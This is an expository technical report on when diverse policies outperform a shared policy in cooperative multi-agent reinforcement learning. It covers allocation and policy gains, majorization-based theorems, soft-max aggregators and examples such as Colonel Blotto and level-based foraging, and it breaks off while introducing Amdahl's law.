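# Heterogeneity gain in cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning: when diverse policies help and whether learning reaches the advantage

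## Teams that share one policy and teams that do not

Cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error to act as a team. An agent is anything that receives observations and chooses actions, such as a mobile robot, a unit in a strategy game or a player in simulated football. The agents share one reward, a number that measures how well the team is doing, and training changes their behaviour to increase it.

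A cooperative team can run copies of one learned policy on every agent or give each agent its own policy. A shared policy takes less compute to train. Separate policies let the agents specialise, which in some tasks can earn the team a higher reward than a shared policy allows. Researchers call this difference in reward the heterogeneity gain. The term can be misleading, because the theoretical gain and the gap between two trained teams can differ in size and even in sign.

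### Agents, observations and a common reward

The usual formal model is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP). *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (Amato, 2024) describes a world whose state the agents generally cannot see in full. At each step, all the agents act at once, each relying on its own observations so far. Their joint action moves the world to a new state, possibly with some randomness, and produces one reward for the whole team and a new private observation for each agent.

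A policy is the rule that turns an agent's history of observations and actions into its next action, or into probabilities over its possible actions. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, usually with a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, that makes later rewards count for less:

G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

A solution is a joint policy, meaning one policy per agent, and the best joint policy is the one with the highest expected return.

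In most current work the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts its weights. Policy gradient methods play many episodes, estimate how the expected return would change with each weight, and move the weights a small step in the direction that increases it. Actions that turned out better than expected become more probable. During training the algorithm may also use information that the agents will lack later, such as their teammates' observations, as long as each finished policy uses only its own agent's history. This is called centralised training for decentralised execution.

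MAPPO is a widely used algorithm of this kind. It extends proximal policy optimisation, a policy gradient method that limits how much a single update can change the policy. A second network, the critic, estimates the expected return from global information and is used only during training. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021) tested MAPPO on four families of cooperative games.

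### One set of weights, several sets, and labels

With full parameter sharing (FuPS), which this report calls a shared policy, every agent uses the same network weights. With separate policies (NoPS), each agent has its own weights, and updating one agent's network does not change the others. A third arrangement (FuPS+ID) keeps the single network but adds an agent label, such as "agent 2", to each agent's observation. *HyperMARL* (Tessera, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) uses these abbreviations, and many benchmark tables use the same or similar names.

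Sharing is the default for practical reasons. In a team of ten agents, a shared network learns from all ten streams of experience, whereas each of ten separate networks learns from only one. Yu and colleagues point out that pooling makes the effective training batch larger as the team grows. Ten separate networks also need ten times the weights of one. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2022) report in *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that most multi-agent policy gradient work shares parameters, and Yu and colleagues do so wherever the agents have identical observation and action spaces. According to *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers often treat sharing as a "benign engineering choice".

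Two agents with the same weights and history have the same action probabilities. They can still act differently if their histories differ, as Amato notes, if they carry different labels, or because each draws its action at random.

### Different weights, different behaviour, different bodies

Two agents are neurally heterogeneous if their weights differ, and behaviourally heterogeneous if they act differently. Neither property implies the other. Two robots that share one network can move in different directions because they stand in different places, and two networks trained separately can learn the same behaviour.

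Bettini, Shankar and Prorok (2023), in *Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Reinforcement Learning*, use a narrower definition, under which agents are behaviourally different only if they can produce different outputs from the same input. Two robots that run the same network but take different roles because of where they stand are then only "apparently" heterogeneous. This report counts such robots as heterogeneous because the reward depends on what the agents do, not on how they came to do it.

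Agents may also differ in body or ability. Bettini, Shankar and Prorok give the example of a small, fast drone with a short battery life and a big, slow ground robot. They contrast this pair with two identical drones that monitor a site together, one surveying from far away and directing the other to spots that need a closer look. Physical and behavioral differences can rarely be separated in human teams, because a goalkeeper's build and habits come together, but they can be separated in simulation. In Bettini, Kortvelesy and Prorok (2024), *The impact of behavioral diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, one of five physically identical football players took up the goalkeeper's role during training without being instructed to.

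*On Symmetry for Characterizing Agent Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Systems* (Wang and Lawry, 2026) offers a stricter test of whether the agents themselves differ. Two agents belong to the same structural type if some relabelling of agents, states, actions and observations swaps them and preserves the value of every joint policy. A common reward does not guarantee that all agents are of one type. Two agents can also act differently under a given policy and still be of the same type. This second point matters most here, because the purest cases of heterogeneity gain involve agents that are interchangeable in every respect but still do best by acting differently.

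### A game with two agents and two tasks

The smallest such case has two identical agents and two tasks, A and B. Each agent picks one task, once, without seeing the other's choice. The team scores 1 if both tasks are covered and 0 otherwise. This is the coverage game, which Fu and colleagues study as the XOR game.

If both agents must make the same fixed choice, one task is always left over and the score is 0. The score is 1 if one agent always takes A and the other always takes B.

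A shared policy can do better than 0 by randomising. Let it choose A with probability *p*, independently for each agent. The team scores when the first agent draws A and the second B, or the other way round, so the expected score is

*p*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)*p* = 2*p*(1 − *p*).

The probability that the agents cover both tasks is largest at *p* = ½, where it equals 0.5. Fu and colleagues use this calculation to prove that no shared policy can do better than a fair coin for each agent. They also show that separate policies can represent the perfect solution and that policy gradient training can find it.

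The bound assumes that nothing distinguishes the agents. With a label for each agent, one network can represent the rule "agent 1 takes A, agent 2 takes B", which scores 1.

### The gain over allocations

Amir, Bettini and Prorok (2025), in *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?*, define the heterogeneity gain without mentioning policies at all. Each of *N* agents has one unit of effort to divide among *M* tasks, and *r*ᵢⱼ is the effort that agent *i* puts into task *j*. An inner aggregator *T* turns all the agents' efforts on one task into a score for that task. An outer aggregator *U* turns the task scores into the team reward:

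*R* = *U*(*T*(efforts on task 1), …, *T*(efforts on task *M*)).

The allocation gain, written Δ*R*, is the best reward over all allocations minus the best reward when every agent uses the same allocation. In the coverage game, efforts are 0 or 1, *T* is the maximum (one agent is enough to cover a task) and *U* is the minimum (the score is that of the least-covered task). The best allocation gives a reward of 1 and the best identical allocation gives 0, so Δ*R* = 1. In general, whether there is a gain depends on the curvature of *T* and *U*.

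The allocation gain depends on whether agents can divide their effort. If each agent could split its effort equally between A and B, both task scores would be 0.5, the identical team would earn 0.5, and the gain would fall to 0.5.

### The gain over policies

A policy is a rule that produces an allocation, and a random policy can give identical agents different allocations. Measuring the benefit of separate policies therefore requires a second quantity, the policy gain. It is the best expected return of separate policies minus that of a shared policy, given what the agents observe and whether they may randomise. In the coverage game without labels, the policy gain is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, half the allocation gain, and it rises to 1 if the agents may not randomise. With labels, it is 0.

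The policy gain also depends on the units of reward. Tessera and colleagues use a version of the game that pays 0.5 when the agents collide. A shared policy then earns at most 0.75, so the policy gain is 0.25, although the strategic problem is the same.

The policy gain is never negative, because separate policies can always reproduce a shared one. Separate networks of the same design can have identical weights, and if the shared network takes a label as input, each separate network can have its own label built in.

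### The gain after training

What experiments report is something else again. The measured gain is the return of a trained team with separate policies minus the return of a trained team with a shared policy. Neither team need have reached the best that its class of policies allows. Call the distance between that best expected return and the return that training attained the learning shortfall. Each trained return is then a best return minus a shortfall, and subtracting one team from the other gives

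**measured gain = policy gain − learning shortfall of separate policies + learning shortfall of the shared policy.**

The identity follows from the definitions and holds in any environment, up to sampling error in the measured returns. It is useful because it shows how many different ways the same experimental number can arise.

The measured gain can be far from the true gain, as some invented results for the coverage game show. If the first agent picks A with probability *p* and the second with probability *q*, the expected score is *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*). Suppose that training without labels stops early. The separate policies pick A with probabilities 0.9 and 0.7 and score 0.34, while the shared policy picks A with probability 0.4 and scores 0.48. The experimenter measures a loss of 0.14 from using separate policies, although the best separate policies score 0.5 more than the best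 shared policy.

Now suppose that the shared policy has labels, so the policy gain is 0. The separate policies have nearly settled on different tasks (0.95 and 0.05) and score 0.905. The two agents in the labelled network have barely begun to behave differently (0.6 and 0.4) and score 0.52. The experimenter therefore measures an advantage of 0.385 for separate policies, although the policy gain is 0.

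| Invented case | Policy gain | Shortfall, separate | Shortfall, shared | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No labels, training stops early | 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.02 | −0.14 |
| Labels, roles only half learned | 0 | 0.095 | 0.48 | +0.385 |

Real experiments show both patterns. Amir and colleagues trained eight agents on eight tasks, with a reward of 1 only if all eight chose the same task. Agents that share one policy can do this as well as agents with different policies, so the true gain is 0, but the measured gain averaged −0.75. Agents with separate networks needed more time to agree on a task, and Amir and colleagues report that longer training brings the negative values to 0.

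Their result for the coverage game is odder, with a measured gain of exactly 1. Since scores lie between 0 and 1, the separate policies must have scored 1 and the shared policy 0, whereas two fair coin flips would average 1/2. Gradient ascent on 2*p*(1 − *p*) leads towards *p* = 1/2, so the most likely explanation is that the evaluation took each policy's most probable action, which made a random policy deterministic. If so, the experiment compared deterministic policies, for which the policy gain is 1. The measured gain does match the allocation gain, but it would not if the evaluation let the shared policy sample its actions.

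Because the policy gain cannot be negative, a measured gain that is negative beyond sampling error means that the separate policies fell further short of their best possible performance than the shared policy did. Yu and colleagues compared the two kinds of team in StarCraft skirmishes, where each agent commands one unit and its observation includes its ID. On the map MMM2, the shared policy won 90.6% of games and the separate policies won 13.0%. The 77.6-point gap comes from training and does not show whether separate policies could have won more than the shared one.

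A positive measured gain is harder to interpret. In *CocoRNA* (2026), where a team of agents designs RNA molecules, sharing parameters lowered performance slightly. The paper tentatively attributes this to the agents needing different local policies for their different sub-tasks. That may be right, but the agents also receive different observations, so one shared network might have been able to represent all those policies and failed to learn them.

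Settling such a case requires knowing the best return each class can achieve, which nobody knows in large environments. Solving a Dec-POMDP exactly is NEXP-complete, so it is impractical beyond small problems, and Amato knew of no model-free method guaranteed to find the global optimum. Sometimes the maximum possible score provides enough information instead. On the StarCraft map called corridor, the shared policy had a median win rate of 100% and the separate policies 82.2%. Since no win rate can exceed 100%, the policy gain on corridor, measured by win rate, is zero or nearly zero, and almost all of the 17.8-point gap is the shortfall of the separate policies.

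## How the shape of the reward decides whether specialists score higher

The allocation gain is easier to find than a policy's best return because it leaves out learning, observations and time, so it can often be solved exactly with algebra. Amir and colleagues show that the gain depends mainly on one property of the reward, namely whether a task score rises or falls when the agents share the same total effort less evenly.

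### The effort matrix

Write the efforts of *N* agents on *M* tasks as a matrix *A*, with one row per agent and one column per task. Two agents and three tasks might give:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Agent 2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

A row is one agent's allocation. Its entries are at least 0 and add up to at most 1, the agent's budget. A column lists what one task receives from each agent. If *a*ⱼ is column *j* and *T*ⱼ is the inner aggregator for task *j*, the team reward is

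*R*(*A*) = *U*(*T*₁(*a*₁), …, *T*_M(*a*_M)).

In a homogeneous team, every agent puts the same effort *c*ⱼ into task *j*, so all the rows are equal. The allocation gain Δ*R* cannot be negative, because the search for the best matrix overall includes matrices with equal rows.

The theory assumes that the aggregators are symmetric, so it does not matter which agent supplied which effort, and that they never decrease when an input increases. Since extra effort never lowers the reward, some best allocation always uses every agent's whole budget. From here on, each row therefore adds up to 1.

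### Majorization

The theory uses majorization to compare how unequal two lists of efforts are. A list *x* majorizes a list *y* when the two have the same total and, for every *k*, the *k* largest entries of *x* add up to at least as much as the *k* largest entries of *y*. For example, suppose three agents put a total effort of 1 into a task, either as *x* = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) or as *y* = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). The largest entry is 0.7 in *x* and 0.5 in *y*, and the two largest add up to 0.9 in *x* and 0.8 in *y*, so *x* majorizes *y*.

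We can also turn *x* into *y* by taking from larger entries and giving to smaller ones. Moving 0.1 from the first agent to the second gives (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), and moving another 0.1 from the first to the third gives (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). Mathematicians call such a step a Robin Hood operation, a name used in *On majorization for polynomials sharing a common interlacer* (2022).

Majorization does not order every pair of vectors. The vector (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) has a larger top entry than (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), but its top two entries have a smaller sum (0.8 versus 0.9), so neither majorizes the other. However, every vector majorizes the uniform vector with the same total, because the average of its *k* largest entries is never below the average of all its entries. A vector with the whole total in one entry majorizes every non-negative vector with that total.

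A symmetric function is Schur-convex if it never falls as its inputs become more unequal in this sense, and Schur-concave if it never rises. It is strictly Schur-convex if its value is higher at *x* than at *y* whenever *x* majorizes *y* and the two are not rearrangements of each other. The plain sum is both Schur-convex and Schur-concave, because such changes leave it the same.

These ideas are much older than multi-agent learning. Hardy, Littlewood and Pólya introduced the word "majorization" in 1934, according to *Contributions of Issai Schur to Analysis* (2007). Arnold (2008) recalls in *Majorization* that the results were scattered across journals in many fields, and that many researchers did not know of them until Marshall and Olkin published a book on the subject in 1979.

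### When uneven effort raises the task scores

Theorem 3.1 of Amir and colleagues covers rewards whose task scores grow with inequality between agents' efforts. Suppose there are at least two agents and two tasks, every *T*ⱼ is strictly Schur-convex, and *U* strictly increases in each task score. Then Δ*R* is positive unless every best homogeneous allocation is trivial, meaning that all agents put their whole budget into the same task.

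The published proof repacks the team's efforts so that agents concentrate on as few tasks as possible. A smaller change is enough:

1. Take a best homogeneous allocation that is not trivial. At least two tasks, say 1 and 2, receive positive efforts *c*₁ and *c*₂ from every agent.
2. Pick a small amount ε, no larger than *c*₁ or *c*₂. Let the first agent move ε from task 2 to task 1, and let the second agent move ε from task 1 to task 2. Both still spend exactly their budgets.
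3. Column 1 is now (*c*₁ + ε, *c*₁ − ε, *c*₁, …, *c*₁). Its total is the same as before, but it is no longer uniform, so it majorizes the old column and its score goes up. The same holds for column 2.
4. No other column has changed. Two task scores are higher and none is lower, so *U* is higher. The new allocation beats the best homogeneous one, and Δ*R* > 0.

The theorem has its exception because the swap works only when both tasks receive effort. If every agent works on task 1 alone, none has effort on task 2 to trade.

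In some of the exceptional cases there is no gain. Suppose each task score is the sum of the squared efforts on that task and *U* adds up the scores, so that the reward is the sum of all the squared entries in the effort matrix. Each agent contributes at most 1 to that sum, and contributes exactly 1 by putting all its effort into any one task. A team of *N* agents can therefore reach the maximum reward, *N*, with everyone on the same task, so dividing the labour cannot raise it.

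In other exceptional cases, there is a gain that the theorem does not establish. One example keeps the squares, has two agents and two tasks, and uses a *U* that raises each score to the power 0.75 before adding. A homogeneous team with allocation (*c*, 1 − *c*) earns 2^0.75 × (*c*^1.5 + (1 − *c*)^1.5). The maximum is about 1.68, at *c* = 0 or *c* = 1, so every best homogeneous allocation is trivial and the swap argument does not apply. Two agents on different tasks still earn 1 + 1 = 2, a gain of about 0.32.

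### When averaging the team costs nothing

Theorem 3.2 deals with the opposite shape. If every *T*ⱼ is Schur-concave, then Δ*R* = 0, whatever non-decreasing *U* the designer chooses.

To prove this, we take any allocation and replace each agent's row with the average of all the rows. The average row also adds up to 1, so every agent can use it. Each task receives the same total effort, now split equally among the agents. The original column majorizes the uniform one, so under a Schur-concave *T*ⱼ the uniform column scores at least as high. No task score falls, so *U* doesn't fall either. For every specialised team, there is therefore a homogeneous team that does at least as well.

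The proof relies on agents being able to divide their effort between tasks. The average of "all on task 1" and "all on task 2" is "half on each", which is impossible for an agent that can only be in one place at a time.

### A test for sums

Checking every pair of vectors by hand would be hopeless, but many rewards have a form that makes it unnecessary. Suppose a task score applies one function *g* to each agent's effort and adds the results:

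*T*(*a*ⱼ) = *g*(*r*₁ⱼ) + *g*(*r*₂ⱼ) + … + *g*(*r*_Nⱼ).

If *g* is strictly convex, so that its graph bends upward, then *T* is strictly Schur-convex. If *g* is strictly concave, *T* is strictly Schur-concave. *Principal Bit Analysis* (2021) includes this standard result in a review of the subject. If two agents both start at *c* and one moves up by ε while the other moves down by ε, convexity means that *g*(*c* + ε) + *g*(*c* − ε) is more than 2*g*(*c*), because the first agent's gain is larger than the second agent's loss. A designer can therefore use the sign of the second derivative of *g* to tell which case applies. With *g*(*r*) = *r*ᵗ and a fixed total effort, unequal efforts score higher when *t* is above 1, equal efforts score higher when *t* is between 0 and 1, and the split makes no difference when *t* = 1.

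A small example shows the test at work. Take two agents and two tasks, let *T* be the sum of squares, and let *U* be the sum of the square roots of the two task scores. If both agents use the allocation (*c*, 1 − *c*), the task scores are 2*c*² and 2(1 − *c*)², and the reward is

√(2*c*²) + √(2(1 − *c*)²) = √2 *c* + √2 (1 − *c*) = √2 ≈ 1.414.

The result does not depend on *c*. Every homogeneous team earns 1.414, including one whose agents all work on one task and one whose agents split their time evenly.

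If the agents start at (0.5, 0.5) and make the swap from the proof with ε = 0.1, their allocations become (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6). Each task then scores 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52, and the reward rises to 2√0.52 ≈ 1.442. Full specialists, with allocations (1, 0) and (0, 1), give each task a score of 1 and earn 2. This is the maximum because the square root of a sum of squares never exceeds the sum of the efforts, which total 2. The allocation gain is 2 − √2 ≈ 0.586.

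The example has a convex inner function and a concave outer one, and Amir and colleagues give a corollary for that whole family. In this family, *g* is strictly convex and non-negative, *U* applies a strictly concave, increasing function *h* to each task score and adds the results, and both *g* and *h* are 0 at 0. Under the corollary, the gain is always positive. Their proof relies on the claim that the best homogeneous allocation must use at least two tasks, which the example with the power 0.75 contradicts. The corollary is still true, because the gain is positive in both possible cases. If a best homogeneous allocation uses at least two tasks, Theorem 3.1 applies. If it puts every agent on one task, moving one agent to another task splits the same total score into two parts, and a strictly concave *h* that starts at 0 gives more for two parts than for the whole.

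### The shape of the outer aggregator

A concave outer aggregator gives more reward to teams that attend to every task. A convex one gives most of its reward for doing very well on one task, which a team can do with all its agents acting alike. Theorem 3.3 shows that Δ*R* = 0 when *U* is strictly Schur-convex and the task scores meet three conditions: they are never negative, a task with no effort scores 0, and the scores always add up to the same constant *C*, however the agents divide their work.

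To prove this, suppose every agent works on task 1. The other tasks then score 0, so task 1 must score *C*, and the list of scores is (*C*, 0, …, 0). This list majorizes every other possible list, so no allocation earns more. Since the agents all do the same thing in this allocation, specialists cannot earn more than identical agents.

The result can fail when the total score is not constant. Suppose a task's score is the largest effort any agent puts into it, and *U* is the sum of the squared scores, which is strictly Schur-convex. Two agents with the same allocation (*c*, 1 − *c*) earn *c*² + (1 − *c*)², which is at most 1. Two agents that specialise in different tasks produce the scores (1, 1) and earn 2. The specialists earn more because specialising raises the total score from 1 to 2.

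The constant-sum condition is also stricter than it looks. Suppose there are at least three tasks and effort is divisible. Put some list of efforts *a* on task 1, another list *b* on task 2, and whatever remains of each agent's budget on task 3. Then move *b* over to task 1. Task 3 has not changed and task 2 now scores 0, so a constant total requires

*T*₁(*a*) + *T*₂(*b*) = *T*₁(*a* + *b*).

Setting *a* to zero shows that *T*₁ and *T*₂ are the same function, and the equation then makes that function additive. The only symmetric, non-decreasing additive functions are multiples of the total effort, and for task scores of that form Theorem 3.2 already gives a gain of zero for every *U*, convex or not. Theorem 3.3 therefore adds to Theorem 3.2 only when there are two tasks, or when effort is indivisible and the averaging argument does not apply.

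Amir and colleagues present curvature as a rule of thumb for outer aggregators when the total varies, and support it with experiments on trained teams rather than a proof.

### The soft-max family and a flaw in one assumption

To move smoothly between rewards that favour specialists and rewards that do not, Amir and colleagues use the soft-max aggregator. It is a weighted average of its inputs, in which input *x*ᵢ has a weight proportional to *e* raised to the power *t x*ᵢ:

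*S*ₜ(*x*) = (*x*₁*e*^(*t x*₁) + … + *x*_N *e*^(*t x*_N)) / (*e*^(*t x*₁) + … + *e*^(*t x*_N)).

When the temperature *t* is 0, the weights are equal and the result is the ordinary mean. A positive *t* gives larger inputs more weight, and the result approaches the maximum as *t* grows. A negative *t* gives smaller inputs more weight, which moves the result towards the minimum.

Theorem 3.4 uses this function twice, with temperature *t* for the task scores and τ for the outer aggregator, in a team with as many agents as tasks. Write σ(*t*, *N*) = *eᵗ*/(*eᵗ* + *N* − 1), which is the soft-max of one effort of 1 and *N* − 1 efforts of 0. Then:

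- if *t* ≤ 0, the gain is 0;
- if *t* > 0 and τ ≤ 0, the gain is at least σ(*t*, *N*) − 1/*N*;
- if *t* > 0 and τ > 0, the gain is at least σ(*t*, *N*) − σ(τ, *N*), or 0 if that difference is negative.

The lower bounds come from one specialised team, in which agent 1 takes task 1, agent 2 takes task 2 and so on. Every task then scores σ(*t*, *N*), and the team's score is a weighted average of these equal scores, so it is also σ(*t*, *N*). The best homogeneous team earns 1/*N* when τ ≤ 0 and σ(τ, *N*) when τ > 0.

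For four agents and four tasks with *t* = 2, σ(2, 4) = 7.389/10.389 ≈ 0.711. With τ = −1, the best homogeneous team earns 0.25 and the gain is at least 0.461. Raising τ to 1 lets the best homogeneous team earn 2.718/5.718 ≈ 0.475 by putting all four agents on one task, which reduces the guaranteed gain to 0.236.

Amir and colleagues list the soft-max as strictly Schur-convex for every positive *t*. This is true for two agents but not for three or more. At *t* = 10, for example, the soft-max scores the efforts (1, 0.1, 0) lower than the more even (1, 0.05, 0.05). Both add up to 1.1, and the first majorizes the second, so a Schur-convex function would score the first at least as high.

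| Efforts | Sum of effort × *e*^(10 × effort) | Sum of *e*^(10 × effort) | Soft-max |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.1, 0) | 22026.7376 | 22030.1841 | 0.999844 |
| (1, 0.05, 0.05) | 22026.6307 | 22029.7632 | 0.999858 |

The more even vector scores higher. Small efforts lower the weighted average, and they lower it more when they are unequal, because making them unequal raises the weight of 0.1 by more than it lowers the weight of 0. The reversal needs a fairly high temperature. Differentiating the formula shows that it cannot occur for efforts between 0 and 1 when *t* is at most 2. Negative temperatures have the mirror-image problem, and at *t* = −10 the soft-max is not Schur-concave everywhere.

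The soft-max can also break the theory's rule that the function be non-decreasing. With *t* = 10, the efforts (1, 0, 0) score 0.999909, more than (1, 0.1, 0), so the task's score falls when a second agent starts to help.

Neither fault changes the results about gains, because the proofs of Theorems 3.1 and 3.2 only compare a list of efforts with the uniform list that has the same total. On a uniform list, the soft-max equals the plain average. On any other list with the same total, a positive *t* gives the larger efforts more weight, so the score is above the average, and a negative *t* puts it below. The proofs need no other properties of the task score.

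Theorem 3.4 also requires an upper bound on the outer soft-max. Task scores lie between 0 and 1, so two scores never differ by more than 1. For positive τ, this means that no single weight can exceed σ(τ, *N*), and the reward is at most σ(τ, *N*) times the sum of the task scores. In a homogeneous team the scores are *c*₁, …, *c*_N and add up to 1. With *t* ≤ 0 they add up to at most 1 for any team, since each score is no higher than the average effort on its task. The reward is therefore at most σ(τ, *N*) for either kind of team, and a homogeneous team reaches this bound when all agents put all their effort into the same task. For τ ≤ 0 the reward cannot exceed the plain average of the scores, which is at most 1/*N*, and an even split achieves 1/*N*. This argument does not use Schur-convexity or require the soft-max to be non-decreasing.

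### Minimum, mean and maximum

The limits of the soft-max are the simplest aggregators to interpret. As an inner aggregator, the maximum describes a task that one agent can do alone, the mean a task where only total effort matters, and the minimum a task limited by the agent that contributes the least effort. As an outer aggregator, the minimum bases the team's reward on its worst task, the mean on all its tasks equally, and the maximum on its best task.

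Amir and colleagues work out the gain for all nine pairs, both when agents can divide their effort freely (divisible) and when each agent picks one task (indivisible). The results in the divisible column below hold when there are at least as many agents as tasks.

| Outer *U* | Inner *T* | Gain, divisible effort (*N* ≥ *M*) | Gain, indivisible effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| any of the three | minimum | 0 | 0 |
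| minimum | mean | 0 | ⌊*N*/*M*⌋/*N* |
| mean or maximum | mean | 0 | 0 |
| minimum | maximum | (*M* − 1)/*M* | 1 if *N* ≥ *M*, otherwise 0 |
| mean | maximum | (*M* − 1)/*M* | (min(*N*, *M*) − 1)/*M* |
| maximum | maximum | 0 | 0 |

(The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down to a whole number.)

If a task's score is the minimum over agents, it is zero whenever one agent stays away, so there is no point in splitting up. If the team's reward is the maximum over tasks, only the best task counts, and all the agents can work on it together. The large gains come when each task's score is the maximum over agents and the reward is the minimum or mean over tasks, because several tasks then count and a second agent on the same task adds nothing.

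Theorem 3.1 as stated does not cover these large gains. The maximum is not strictly Schur-convex, since (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) both score 0.5, and the minimum does not rise when only one of several tied lowest scores improves. The gains therefore need a direct calculation, which also shows why the divisible column requires *N* ≥ *M*, a condition missing from the published table.

Take the mean outside and the maximum inside. In a homogeneous team the task scores are *c*₁, …, *c*_M, which add up to 1, so the reward is 1/*M*. In any other team, each task score is at most 1, so the scores cannot add up to more than *M*. Each score is also no larger than the total effort on its task, so together they cannot exceed the team's total effort, *N*. Agents who each take a different task, as far as the tasks go round, reach the smaller of the two limits. The gain is therefore

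(min(*N*, *M*) − 1)/*M*.

With two agents and three tasks this is 1/3, whereas (*M* − 1)/*M* would give 2/3, a gain that would need a third agent.

When the outer function is the minimum, a small team does even worse if the tasks do not divide evenly among the agents. With two agents and three tasks, one agent must supply the largest effort on two tasks, and at least one of those efforts is no more than 0.5. The best reward is therefore 0.5, from the allocations (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The best homogeneous team splits its effort equally among the three tasks and earns 1/3, so the gain is only 1/6. In general, one agent must supply the largest effort on at least ⌈*M*/*N*⌉ tasks, where the brackets mean rounding up, so the gain is 1/⌈*M*/*N*⌉ − 1/*M*. This equals (min(*N*, *M*) − 1)/*M* when *N* divides *M* or when *N* ≥ *M*. The matrix games in which Amir and colleagues trained teams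 had at least as many agents as tasks, so the missing condition did not affect them.

The entry with the minimum outside and the mean inside shows most clearly how indivisible effort creates a gain. Suppose four agents face two tasks. If they can divide their effort, each gives half to each task, both tasks score 0.5, and no specialised team does better. If each agent must pick one task, identical agents all pick the same one and earn 0 because the other is left empty, while a team that splits into two pairs, one per task, earns 0.5.

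### Colonel Blotto and level-based foraging

Two well-known games show the same contrast in a less abstract setting. In a Colonel Blotto game, two players divide their forces among several battlefields, and whoever sends more to a battlefield wins it. *Finding mixed-strategy equilibria of continuous-action games without gradients using randomized policy networks* (2022) mentions political campaigns and competition in research and development among the situations the game resembles. Amir and colleagues replace one player with a team of colonels who have equal numbers of troops and fight an opponent who draws allocations from a fixed distribution. Battlefield *j* is worth *v*ⱼ, and its task score is *v*ⱼ times the probability that the colonels' combined force there exceeds the opponent's.

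The score depends only on the combined force sent to each field. One colonel with 100 soldiers is as good as two with 50 each, so the score is Schur-concave (and also Schur-convex), and the gain is zero by Theorem 3.2. The colonels can match any team of specialists by all using the average of the specialists' plans, which sends the same total to each field.

That changes if each colonel must send their whole force to one field. Suppose two colonels, each with a force of 1, face an opponent who always places 0.6 on each of two fields worth 1 each. With divisible forces, both colonels can send half to each field, which puts a total of 1 on each and wins both. With indivisible forces, colonels who make the same choice put 2 on one field and nothing on the other, so they win only one field, while colonels who choose different fields win both. The gain rises from 0 to 1 even though the payoff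 rule is the same.

Amir and colleagues also consider a variant in which colonels can divide their forces, but troops of different colonels work badly together, so two half-forces achieve less than one whole force. If this loss makes the task score strictly Schur-convex, specialists have an advantage whenever the best common plan uses more than one field.

Level-based foraging is a standard test environment for cooperative learning. Food items are scattered on a grid, and each agent and item has a level. Agents next to an item can try to load it, and they succeed if their levels add up to at least the item's level (*Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks*, 2020). Amir and colleagues simplify this to a single step in which every agent has level 1 and contributes to one item or to none. An item of level *L* is worth *L* if at least *L* agents choose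 it and 0 otherwise, and the reward is the total value collected.

Again only the total effort on an item counts, but an agent cannot be at two items at once. With items of level 1, agents who all choose the same item collect one, and agents who spread out collect as many as there are agents or items, whichever is fewer. Items of higher levels need larger groups. Suppose six agents find four items of level 2. Identical agents all go to the same item and collect 2. Three pairs collect three items, worth 6 in total, so the gain is 4. If agents could divide their effort, six identical agents could each give a third to each of three items. Each item would receive 6 × 1/3 = 2, so they would also collect 6 and the gain would disappear.

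When items have different levels, there is no equally simple formula. Amir and colleagues expect a gain whenever the team can collect a set of items worth more than the best single item that all the agents could collect together.

### What the theory assumes

The theorems apply to interchangeable agents and can fail when agents differ in ability. Suppose one agent produces 2 units per unit of effort on task A and 1 on task B, the other does the reverse, and the reward is the smaller of the two total outputs. If both agents use the allocation (*c*, 1 − *c*), the totals are 3*c* and 3(1 − *c*), so the highest reward they can earn is 1.5. If each works only on its strong task, they earn 2. Specializing helps because output depends on which agent supplies the effort. If the agents were equally skilled, each task's output would depend only on the total effort spent on it, and this reward would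 give no gain.

The aggregators must also be non-decreasing. Two robots that block each other in a doorway break this rule, because the second one's effort makes the result worse. It may then be best to leave part of a budget unused, and the last step in the proof of Theorem 3.2 no longer holds for every outer function. The results for the soft-max still hold only because of a separate argument. Amir and colleagues note that in some domains, such as multi-robot manipulation, it may be impossible to write the reward in terms of efforts on separate tasks, so the framework would not apply.

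The allocation is also a single, fixed choice. The agents observe nothing beforehand, and the homogeneous team cannot randomise, although a shared policy can. The theorems do not account for how one choice affects later options. Amir and colleagues apply them to longer episodes by treating each step's reward as a new allocation problem, and they leave open how the environment's dynamics affect the gain.

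Those rules can greatly change how much specialists gain over an episode. Suppose four agents collect three level-1 items that vanish once collected, walking takes no time, and rewards are discounted by a factor of 0.99 per step. Specialists who spread out collect all three items at once and earn 3. Agents who always choose the same item collect them one at a time and earn 1 + 0.99 + 0.9801 = 2.9701. The allocation gain in the first step is 2, but over the whole episode the specialists earn only about 0.03 more. If new items replaced the collected ones at every step, the specialists would keep earning 3 per step while the other agents earned 1.

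## Bottlenecks, exploration and disturbances as sources of advantage

In the foraging episode, the specialists' advantage nearly disappeared because items vanished once collected. An environment can also create an advantage that the reward does not. If two cooks earn one point for every soup, the scoring rule gives them no reason to do different jobs, but a kitchen with a single pot or a passage too narrow for two may.

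### Amdahl's law in a kitchen

*Predicting Multi-Agent Specialization via Task Parallelizability* (Mieczkowski, Mon-Williams and colleagues, 2025) proposes that specialists do better than generalists when agents cannot work in parallel. Here, a generalist does the whole task, and a specialist does only some of its steps.

They start from Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to estimate how much faster a job runs on several processors. If a fraction *f* of the job can run *s* times faster and the rest must run serially, the speed-up is 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*). However large *s* becomes, the speed-up never exceeds 1/(1 − *f*).

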